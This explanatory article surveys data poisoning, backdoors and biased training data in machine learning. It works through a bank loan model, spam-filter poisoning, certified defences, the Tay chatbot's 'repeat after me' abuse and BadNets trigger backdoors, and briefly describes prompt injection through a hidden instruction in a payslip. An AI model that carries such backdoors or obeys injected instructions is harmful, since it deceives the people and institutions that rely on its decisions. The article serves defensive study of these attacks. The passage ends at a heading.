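# Data poisoning, misconfiguration and biased training data as security weaknesses of AI systems

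## Training data, configuration and bias as points of attack

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples. An engineer supplies training data and a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The owner then runs the model on new cases. Most of what the model does comes from the data and the training settings rather than from code that a person wrote and can read. Anyone who can change the data or the settings can therefore change the model's behaviour before its owner first uses it.

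Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to make a model behave as the attacker wants. A misconfiguration is a setting, permission or default that gives people or programs more access than the owner intended. Bias in training data may arise by accident, or an attacker may plant it. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners published joint guidance on protecting AI data from development through to operation, announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). According to JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*, the guidance concentrates on three risks: weak data supply chains, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Drift can make a model worse without any attacker, because the world changes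 after the training data is collected.

### Who can write to a bank's loan model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that wants a model to decide loan applications. The model takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of attacks and defences, sorts attacks by the point at which they enter the development process. Applying the same sorting to the loan model shows how many people handle it.

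The bank starts by collecting old applications, repayment records and files from credit bureaus or data vendors. Applicants, branch staff, vendors and anyone who can interfere with a file in transit can all add to or alter this data. If a vendor added invented customers who all had the same employer and a spotless repayment history, the model would learn to treat that employer as a sign of a safe loan. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking every record by hand is impractical because modern data sets are so large.

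Each old loan then needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give: repaid or defaulted. Collections staff, contractors who settle unclear cases and whoever maintains the labelling script can all alter it. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that inverting the labels on chosen customer profiles can make a credit model approve risky loans or refuse sound borrowers. In one experiment they review, Kure and co-workers swapped 5% of the labels in an insurance-fraud data set at random, which required no knowledge of the model. The model's recall, the share of real frauds it caught, fell from 88% to 47%. In another, Gallagher and co-workers swapped the buy and sell labels on the least profitable 10% of a trading model's training examples, which raised losses by more than 130%. Neither test used loan data, so a bank can't use these figures to estimate its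 own exposure.

The labelled records go into a database or cloud store. Programmers usually test ordinary software with made-up data and leave the real records in the live system, but a machine learning model has to train on real records, so its development environment holds the sensitive data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, lists this among the features that set AI development apart. Data engineers, automated accounts and backup jobs can write to the store, and so can anyone mistakenly given write access. Mistaken read access leaks customers' details, while write access also lets its holder edit what the model will learn.

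During training, the points of attack also include the training code, third-party libraries, the settings file and the random numbers from which the algorithm starts. Changing a single setting can have as much effect as adding thousands of false records. If somebody sets the penalty for missing a default close to zero, the model will approve loans too freely even though every record is true. Libraries that run inside the training environment may also have access to the data and the parameters. A bank that outsources training hands all of this to the contractor. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a case in which a dishonest contractor runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Several banks may instead train a fraud model jointly by federated learning, in which each keeps its customers' data and sends only parameter updates to a central server.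 Privacy rules stop the server from inspecting the data behind an update, which a dishonest participant can exploit.

The bank next validates the model by running it on records held back from training and comparing the answers with the labels. Anyone who chooses or stores those records, or sets the pass mark, can influence the result. In the example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the contractor's model contains a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model still passes because the held-back applicants look like ordinary applicants. The contractor can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that alters a few details of an application and guarantees approval.

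At release, the bank puts the model file and its configuration into its live system. Someone with access to the file store could replace the approved model with another. Even with access to the configuration alone, an attacker could change the approval threshold, which would affect real decisions without altering the validated model file.

Finally, the bank retrains the model on the outcomes of its new loans, so customers again supply the training data. Zeng and colleagues describe a test by Zhan and co-workers in which an attacker added a few malicious examples at each round of retraining. The error rate was 0% at the first round, 0.21% at the fifth, 0.73% at the tenth and 30% at the fifteenth. A reviewer who checked at the tenth round would have found little to worry about. The data were synthetic and had only two dimensions, so a credit model might react quite differently. The bank also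 observes repayment only on loans it granted, so if the model wrongly refuses a group of people, no later repayment record will correct the error.

### Goals and means of a poisoning attack

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning causes the loan model to make more mistakes on all applicants, perhaps until the bank stops using it. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for particular cases, such as one named applicant, who need not alter anything in the application. A backdoor changes the answer for any input that contains the trigger. To profit from a backdoor at the bank, the attacker has to poison the training data and later submit an application containing the trigger, or have someone else submit one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,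 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls indiscriminate poisoning "availability poisoning" because it denies people a working system. OWASP calls it "sabotage" and classes backdoors as "targeted" poisoning, so "targeted" can mean different attacks in different documents.

The attacker's goal largely determines how visible a poisoning attack is. An attack that causes general damage shows up in ordinary performance figures. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that a backdoored model may keep its strong accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Many defences therefore work on the data, assuming that poisoned records look unusual, but an attacker can design records that look normal. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports tests of such an attack on models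 that predict a number, using several data sets, including one of loans. The attack gave up some damage to lower its chance of detection, and existing defences protected poorly against it.

What the attacker controls is a separate matter from what the attacker wants.

| What the attacker controls | Usual name | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Label flipping | A contractor marks repaid loans as defaults |
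| Examples, while the labels stay true | Clean-label poisoning | A customer submits crafted applications and the bank's own ledger supplies the labels |
| Examples and labels | Data modification | A vendor sells invented customers with invented repayment histories |
| The training run | Model poisoning, or malicious outsourced training | A contractor tampers with the code, settings or random numbers |
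| The finished file | Model poisoning, through the supply chain if a supplier does it | An intruder swaps the approved model for another |

Clean-label poisoning is often the realistic attack, because outsiders can usually submit examples but seldom get to label them. At least for backdoors, it typically requires more poisoned examples than an attack that also controls the labels. An attacker who controls the training run is in a much stronger position. The bank may never learn what data the contractor used, and the contractor's main constraint is that the model must still pass validation.

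Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model alone and crafts an input to fool it. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) gives an example of evasion in peer-to-peer lending. Crafted applications lowered the model's ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, from 0.906 to about 0.87. The share of defaulting loans that the model caught fell further, from 76% to 60% under one of the attacks, DeepFool. The model's parameters did not change, so it would have performed as usual once ordinary applications returned, whereas a poisoned model stays faulty until somebody retrains or repairs it.

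Prompt injection is a different kind of attack that works on language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they process as text in the same channel. If the bank used a language model to summarise applicants' documents, an applicant could hide a sentence in a payslip telling it to recommend approval. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this from poisoning, which they place in the training stage. OWASP uses the term "data poisoning" more broadly, to include the manipulation of reference documents that a language model consults while answering. The narrower usage is more helpful because deleting a bad document from a reference store removes its influence, whereas deleting a bad record after training leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

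### Three senses of bias

People who call a loan model biased may mean that its training data are unrepresentative, that its decisions fall unequally on different groups, or that someone deliberately slanted it. Data may be unrepresentative because the bank has lent mostly through city branches, for example, which leaves the model with few rural customers to learn from and makes its predictions about farmers poor. Either of the first two problems can occur without the other. For instance, representative data can produce unequal decisions if they record years of prejudiced lending.

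*Adversarial Bias* (2025) illustrates planted bias in a simple form with a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each possible answer by how often it has occurred with each feature of the case. Adding one record that pairs a group with an outcome raises that outcome's score for similar people in the group and lowers the opposite outcome's score. An attacker who keeps adding records in which group and outcome match will push the classifier towards deciding by group. Attackers need fewer records if they first train a stand-in model and then target realistic cases that it doesn't yet classify the way they want.

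Two formulas measure unequal outcomes. Demographic parity difference, which some papers call statistical parity difference, is the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions:

P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

If the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, the difference is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Equal opportunity difference is the same gap, counted only among people who deserve the favourable decision, which for a loan means those who would repay:

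P(approved | would repay, group A) − P(approved | would repay, group B)

This second measure can take very different values for the same 60 and 40 approvals. Suppose 50 people in group A would repay and the bank approves 45 of them, while 30 in group B would repay and the bank approves 27. Both rates are 0.90, so the difference is zero. If instead 50 people in group B would repay and the bank approves 30 of them, B's rate falls to 0.60 and the difference is 0.30.

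The second formula is open to attack because it depends on labels. In the last case, an attacker with access to the audit records could relabel as defaulters the 20 good applicants whom the bank refused in group B. The measured approval rate among group B's "good" applicants would rise from 0.60 to 1.00, even though the bank's decisions hadn't changed. Demographic parity difference ignores the repayment labels, so relabeling doesn't affect it, but for the same reason it can't distinguish deserved refusals from undeserved ones.

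### Two meanings of "black box"

In writing about attacks, "black box" usually describes the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings; researchers study this case mainly to find the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or none of this and can at most send queries and see the answers. Cinà and colleagues add that most "black-box" poisoning in the literature assumes more knowledge than the name suggests. In these attacks, the attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model, works out the poison against the substitute and relies on it also working against the real target.

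Writers on accountability also use "black box" for a model that nobody can understand, even with the complete file open, though "opaque model" is a clearer name. Such a model has no code to search for a backdoor, as OWASP puts it, and people cannot interpret its parameters by looking at them. A bank's own engineer can have white-box access to a model and still not understand it. Goldwasser and colleagues give "black-box" and "white-box" another meaning, which is how much the person checking the model may see, and warn in a footnote that this departs from usual practice.

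### How the weaknesses combine

Poisoning research tends to assume that an attacker already controls some of the training data, and often leaves aside how the attacker gained that control. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, expressly assign attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. Misconfiguration is therefore often left out, although it can give an attacker the write access to poison the data. The poisoning may then produce a biased model, and opacity makes this harder to detect. Each of these problems can also occur without the one before it, since a dishonest data vendor doesn't need a misconfigured server and many models are biased without any attack. But investigators have found real pipelines open to outsiders, so the full sequence is worth examining.

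In a hypothetical case, the bank holds 100,000 loan records, including 2,000 from one postcode, where 1,800 borrowers repaid. A former contractor's account can still write to the store, and somebody uses it to relabel 900 of those repaid loans as defaults. The poison rate, the share of training examples the attacker controls, is only 0.9%, but 1,100 of the postcode's 2,000 loans now appear to have defaulted. A model that gives weight to addresses may therefore refuse everyone who lives there. If most of the postcode's residents belong to one ethnic group, the demographic parity difference grows.

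Validation may miss this. If the bank takes its test records from the same store, about 45% of the postcode's test labels are false. A model that refuses the whole postcode then gets the same score as a sound model that approves exactly the people who repaid, because each model's decisions contradict 45% of the labels there. Test records with true labels would expose the difference, but it amounts to only 1.8 percentage points of overall accuracy, and the bank would have to break the results down by postcode to see where the errors lie. Inspecting the model might also help if it is a simple scorecard with one visible weight for each postcode. In a large neural network, an auditor could not find the penalty in any single place.

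## 2004–2015: Spam filters and the first mathematics of poisoning

A model trained on past examples works well only while new cases follow the same distribution as its training data. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity. An engineer who accepts it can minimise error on the training set and expect a similar error later. Spam broke the assumption because spammers changed their messages in response to the filters, and because the filters' owners kept up by retraining them on incoming mail, some of which spammers had written.

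Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, thought that spammers and filter authors were again countering each other's moves, a cycle filter authors had hoped to escape. He recalls that most people in the field had expected Bayesian filters, which learn from word counts, to beat the spammers because retraining let the filters adapt.

The best-known early attacks evaded the spam filter without altering it. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming described training a second filter on the responses of the first to find words that would get spam past it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues reviewed this work in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), then asked what an attacker could do by influencing the training. They called such attacks "causative" and divided them into integrity attacks, which let something harmful through, and availability attacks, which make the system unusable. They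 worried most about models that retrain continuously, because an attacker can shift such a model gradually and the change may be hard to notice.

They worked out the cost of a gradual attack for a very simple detector of network intrusions. The detector treats everything within a fixed radius of the average of past traffic as normal. It retrains only on traffic that it has already accepted, which sounds cautious. An attacker who wants it to accept one particular abnormal point sends traffic that lies just inside the boundary, on the side facing that point. The average moves, the boundary moves with it, and the attacker repeats the process from the new position. If the detector starts with N clean points and the attacker needs to move it by D radii, the number of attack points must be at least

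N × (e^D − 1)

With 1,000 clean points, an attacker needs at least 105 attack points to move the detector by a tenth of its radius, 1,718 to move it by one radius and 6,389 to move it by two. A long clean history therefore protects the detector, and the number of points needed rises steeply with distance. Spreading the attack over more rounds of retraining reduces that number. In the version of the model with no clean history, a shift of three radii takes at least 27 points over four rounds but only 10 over ten rounds. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker supplies all the traffic after the start, so an attacker whose points mix with ordinary traffic would presumably need more.

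Barreno and colleagues also drew on an older theorem by Kearns and Li, which limits how much poisoning any learning algorithm can withstand. To keep its error below ε, a learner generally needs the attacker's share of the training points to be below ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9% for a target error of 10% and just under 1% for a target error of 1%. Barreno's group described its proposed defences as speculative. One was regularisation, which penalises complicated models so that they follow individual examples less closely.

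### Poisoning SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers. Every attack message enters the training set correctly labelled as spam, so the attack works without any labelling mistakes.

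SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h(w) is the same share for legitimate messages. A smoothing step then adjusts the scores, mainly those of rare words. To classify a new message, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the message's most informative words. By default it marks the message as legitimate if the result is 0.15 or less, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

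The attacker sends spam containing as many ordinary words as possible. In a training set of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages has a score of 0.09, which counts as good evidence that a message is legitimate. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages containing the word, the word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.68. The same happens to every other word in the attack messages, so legitimate mail made up of such words starts to look like spam.

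In the experiment, Nelson and colleagues added attack messages to a training set of 10,000 real messages. The attack messages contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Their conclusion does not separate mail marked "spam" from mail marked "unsure" in this figure, though they considered "unsure" almost as bad for the user. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

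The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were enormous. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so the poison rate was about 86% by words. A limit on message length would have caught this version. Nelson and colleagues conceded that a smaller attack would be harder to detect and thought an attacker could adapt to size checks, but they did not test this.

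A second attack needed far fewer words. A contractor who wants to stop a customer from reading a rival's bid can send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. Nelson and colleagues simulated this attack on 20 legitimate messages, using 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. Twenty targets is a small sample, but the attack is worrying because the rest of the customer's mail could arrive as usual.

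### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Nelson and colleagues could find the best attack on SpamBayes by reasoning alone. Adding a word to an attack message leaves the scores of other words unchanged, and raising one word's score never lowers the score of a whole message. The attacker should therefore include every word that the victim's legitimate mail might contain. Most models offer no such shortcut, because each training example can affect how the model treats everything else. The attacker then has to solve a problem with two levels:

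maximise over P: L(θ*, V)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ, C ∪ P)

C is the clean training data, P the poisoned points, θ the model's parameters and V a set of cases on which the attacker wants errors. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The lower line is ordinary training, in which the defender fits the model to the clean and poisoned points together. In the upper line, the attacker chooses the poisoned points, knowing that the defender will train on them. An attacker with a different aim needs to change only the upper loss, and researchers later replaced that loss with a measure of unfairness. Finding the best poisoned points by trial and error is difficult because the model would have to be retrained for each candidate set.

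Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found an approximate solution for one popular classifier. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin it can find, while tolerating some errors. Examples well clear of the margin have no effect on the boundary, so an attacker's point has to lie where it does have an effect. Their procedure places a single point:

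1. Train the machine on the clean data.
2. Copy an example from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
3. Add this point to the training data and update the machine.
4. Calculate which small movement of the point would most increase the loss on a validation set that the attacker has collected.
5. Move the point a short, fixed distance in that direction and return to step 3, stopping once the loss hardly rises any more.

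They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), summed over the validation examples. The true label y is +1 or −1, and f(x) is the machine's score for the example. A correctly classified example outside the margin adds nothing to the loss, and a misclassified example adds more the further it is from the boundary.

To choose the direction, the attacker has to predict how moving the point will change the boundary. The trained machine satisfies a known set of equations, which also give the rate at which the solution changes as one point moves, as long as the same examples stay on the margin. The attacker can therefore calculate the best direction without retraining the machine for each possible direction. The prediction holds only for small movements, so the steps have to be short. The procedure may also stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

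Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, using 100 training images for each of three tasks, which were telling 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts with a randomly chosen image with a false label, which did much less harm before it was modified. As the attack progressed, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it looked more like a 1, making the false label more plausible.

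These are individual runs on a very small training set, in which one image is about 1% of the data. When Biggio and colleagues added more points and averaged over many runs, the error rose steadily with the share of poisoned data but varied considerably from run to run. The attacker in their tests also knew the training data and chose the labels of the poisoned points. They pointed out that someone who sends mail to a spam filter usually can't choose its label, and may struggle to write a real message with the calculated features.

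### Why removing outliers limits the damage

Biggio and colleagues found that the error surface had no upper limit for a machine with a straight boundary, so they had to keep the poisoned point from moving too far from the real data. A much simpler filter, which gives each message a score, shows why. Its training set has 100 legitimate messages with an average score of 2 and 100 spam messages with an average score of 8. The filter sets its cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 5, and blocks every message that scores higher.

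An attacker now gets ten messages with a score of 20 into the training set, labelled as legitimate. The average for legitimate mail becomes (100 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 110 = 3.64, and the cut-off moves to (3.64 + 8) / 2 = 5.82. Spam that scores between 5 and 5.82 reaches the inbox. Had the ten messages scored 200, the cut-off would have moved to 14 and the filter would have let through nearly all spam.

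The obvious defence is to cap scores at 10. With the cap, the same ten messages raise the legitimate average only to 2.73 and the cut-off to 5.36, less than half the shift they cause without it. The attacker can make up for the cap by sending more messages, and 26 that score 10 move the cut-off to 5.83. The cut-off still can never pass 9, however many messages arrive, because the average for legitimate mail cannot exceed 10. A lower cap would lower this limit, but it would also distort unusually high scores from genuine messages. Discarding messages above 10 instead of capping them changes little, since the attacker can send messages that score exactly 10.

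In practice the defender also has to derive the limit from data, which may itself be poisoned. If the filter accepts "legitimate" messages up to 8 points above the legitimate average, the limit starts at 10. Ten poisoned messages at that limit raise the average by 0.73 and the limit to 10.73, so the next batch can be further from the original average. This is the creeping attack that Barreno and colleagues analysed, here directed at the defence.

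### Defences and the replies to them

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each message before the filter trains on it. RONI trains the filter on 20 messages, with and without the candidate, and counts how many of 50 other messages the filter misclassifies each time. It repeats this with five random samples and discards the candidate if it clearly makes the filter worse. The training sets are small enough for one message to have a visible effect. In the cut-off example, one message that scores 20 moves the cut-off from 5 to 5.82 if the training set has 20 messages, but only to 5.09 if it has 200.

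In a preliminary test, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested adopting the scheme, and Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like it intuitively when training his filter by hand. However, RONI failed against the attack on a rival's bid. That attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the harm may not show in the mail the defender uses for the test.

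Removing outliers before training, which researchers call data sanitisation, was the more general defence. By 2017 there were several versions, which their designers had mostly tested against known attacks. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, objected that such tests cannot rule out a better attack, and calculated a limit on the damage from every attack that passes a given filter. For an attacker who adds poison equal to a fraction ε of the clean data, the limit is the smallest value, over all models θ, of

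(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point that passes the filter)

The derivation starts from the loss on new cases, which should be close to the loss on the clean training data if there is enough data and the model does not overfit. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poison cannot lower the total. The defender's training minimises that total, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of any other fixed model on the same data. Against a fixed model, the attacker's best option is to repeat the single worst point that the filter allows. Any one model that does well on the clean data and tolerably on its worst allowed point therefore gives a ceiling on the loss on new cases under any attack. The ceiling is approximate, because it also assumes that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter.

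Steinhardt and colleagues first studied a filter that is given the true centre of each class and removes points far from it. Even with ε at 30%, the certified error was at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and at most 10% for telling photographs of dogs from those of fish. The strongest attack they could construct reached only 4%. But no real defender knows the true centres. When the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, an attack at the same ε shifted the estimates and raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on the photographs. With ε at 5% or less, both data sets remained safe.

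Text was much harder to defend. On reviews from the film site IMDB, poison equal to 3% of the data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, which gives an attacker many ways to poison the data while staying within the filter's limits. The defender needs clean data to compute the certificate, so it can help in choosing a defence but cannot show that a model already trained on suspect data is safe. It also requires a convex loss, meaning that training cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest, and this excludes ordinary neural networks.

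Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks against five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the filters, so sanitisation stopped attacks that were not designed to evade it. They then designed new attacks to pass any of the five filters.

| What the filter removes | How the poison passes |
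|---|---|
| Points far from the average of their class | The attacker searches only among points inside the limit |
| Points far out along the line between the two class averages | The same restricted search |
| Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Clustered points give the model a reason to fit them |
| Points outside the main directions in which the data vary | A cluster can become one of the main directions |
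| Points far from their nearest neighbours | Poisoned points are one another's neighbours |

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poison need not weaken the attack, even though the attacker gives up the freedom to spread it out. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, and a fixed filter of a common kind, copies of two distinct points, one for each class, can produce any model that a more varied attack could. The attacker can add a little random noise to each copy so that the defender can't remove them by deleting exact duplicates.

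They also found a faster way to handle the two-level problem. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters that fit the clean training data fairly well but do badly on the test cases, then looks for poison that leads training to parameters close to the decoys. This took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17% on a spam data set from the company Enron, compared with 286 minutes for an improved version of the method that moves points step by step.

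With 3% poison, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron mail and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used. They had almost no effect on the 1s and 7s, which was consistent with the earlier certificate. The attacker knew the clean data, the training method and the test set. The poisoned messages were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person reading them could well have noticed something wrong. The results are strong evidence against relying on automatic filters alone, but weaker evidence about what a less informed outsider could do.

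Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, a defence Barreno and colleagues had suggested in 2006, can make a model easier to poison. Regularisation reduces the influence of any single point, but it also makes the model less able to fit the few poisoned points, so they keep influencing the decision boundary. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) raises the broader objection that outlier filters assess each point using the training data or the model, both of which the attacker may already have corrupted.

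Work on certificates has since moved beyond the simple classifiers of 2017. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) gives guarantees for models trained by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, and extends them to backdoors. It also describes concurrent work by Gosch and co-workers, who obtained certificates for neural networks by showing that a network can be treated as equivalent to a support vector machine.

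## 2016–2019: Backdoors that ordinary testing does not show

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot designed to chat like a good-natured young American woman, on Twitter. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay was parroting racially and politically charged remarks and that it eventually produced its own. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in a blog post two days after the launch. A spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated an effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

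Lee did not name the missing safeguard in the passages that the press quoted. *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), in the student newspaper The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, reports that users could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever followed. If that is right, some of the offensive output came from a badly chosen feature rather than data poisoning, because Tay did not have to learn anything to repeat abuse. A filter on the repeated text could have caught much of it.

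The posts that Tay itself composed are harder to classify. If Tay updated its parameters on users' messages, the posts were a result of poisoning, and the missing safeguard was a check on those messages before training. But Tay may only have drawn on the current conversation, and Microsoft's quoted statements don't establish which happened.

### BadNets: a backdoor from an outside trainer

Tay failed in public, and its owner noticed at once. The early attacks on spam filters and digit classifiers had mostly aimed at visible damage too, by raising the error rate. From 2017 researchers paid more attention to attackers who want the owner to accept the model. These attackers have to keep accuracy high on clean inputs while making the model give their chosen answer on inputs that contain a trigger.

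In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who lacks the computing power to train a large neural network and outsources the work. The customer supplies the training data and specifies the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the network's layers. The trainer sends back the parameters. The customer runs the network on validation images that the trainer has never seen and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set level. A dishonest trainer may add images, change labels, alter the training settings or write parameters by hand, but can't change the architecture. A trainer who could change it could attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether one ordinary network could learn both to classify normal images correctly and to respond to the trigger.

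The researchers started with a standard network for recognizing handwritten digits, which classified 99.5% of test images correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is dark in every genuine image. They copied some training images, added the trigger, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. They ran 90 attacks, one for each way of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack success rate never fell below 99.91%. In a harder version, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up. The attack success rate was then 99.4%, and the error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the network trained without poisoned images.

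The attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, which is a high poison rate. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust the training settings, which an attacker who only supplied data could not have done.

The next experiment used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the network to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

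| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square as trigger | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb as trigger | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower as trigger | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The overall figures would probably satisfy a customer, but the bomb network lost 12 points on speed-limit signs. A customer who knew how well a network without a backdoor does on each class might have questioned that drop, but customers who outsource training usually have no such network for comparison. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

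In another version, the trigger made the network misclassify signs as any other class. The network classified 1.3% of signs with the sticker correctly, whereas a network without the backdoor classified 82.0% correctly, so the sticker did not hide the sign. In the last of the backdoored network's convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present.

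### Reusing a backdoored network

Many developers adapt a network that somebody else has trained to a new task instead of training one from scratch. This is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues took the network with the any-wrong-class backdoor and played the part of a user who wants to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers and used clean Swedish pictures to retrain only the later layers, which turn features into a decision.

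The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, against 72.7% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. With the trigger present, the scores were 61.6% and 70.2%. The backdoor had therefore survived, but it was weaker than in the US network, where the trigger had cut accuracy to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues then multiplied the inputs to the trigger neurons by 20 before handing over the US network. This lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% loss reported in the paper's abstract matches this strengthened version.

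The user's retraining never touched the layers that contained the trigger neurons, so the backdoor's survival is not very surprising. The experiment is still relevant because many people adapted networks this way. The most popular repository at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, offered 39 models through a wiki page that an attacker could edit. Gu and colleagues found 22 description pages without a hash, a short fingerprint that lets users check whether a file has changed. One model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had forgotten to update the hash.

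### Why a network can learn a trigger without losing accuracy

In the earlier attacks on simple classifiers, poisoned points contradicted the clean data, and a model with a single straight boundary had to compromise between them. A backdoor need not force a compromise. Suppose that a network computes its score for "speed limit" as

score(x) = g(x) + w × d(x)

Here g(x) is the score that a network without the backdoor would give to image x, d(x) is the output of neurons that detect the trigger, and w is a large weight. On a clean image, d(x) is zero, so the score is g(x). When the sticker is present, d(x) is 1 and the extra term is large enough to change the classification. If g(x) for a stop sign is 6 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", a sticker and a weight of 10 raise "speed limit" to 11.

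Training can produce something like this arrangement without anyone designing it. The trigger never occurs in clean images, so a detector for it does not reduce accuracy on them, and in the poisoned images the trigger is the most reliable clue to the label. A network with many more parameters than it needs for the ordinary task has room for the detector. Real networks do not separate the two terms so completely, as the loss on speed-limit signs shows.

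The same reasoning explains why clean accuracy is no evidence against a backdoor. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy on triggered inputs

When q is zero, the second term disappears, and the measured accuracy is the same whether the backdoor works every time or does not exist. A larger test set doesn't help unless it contains the trigger. Even if one test image in 10,000 contained it, a backdoor that always worked would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. To test for the trigger directly, the customer would need to know what it looks like, and only the attacker knows that.

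### Poisoned images with correct labels

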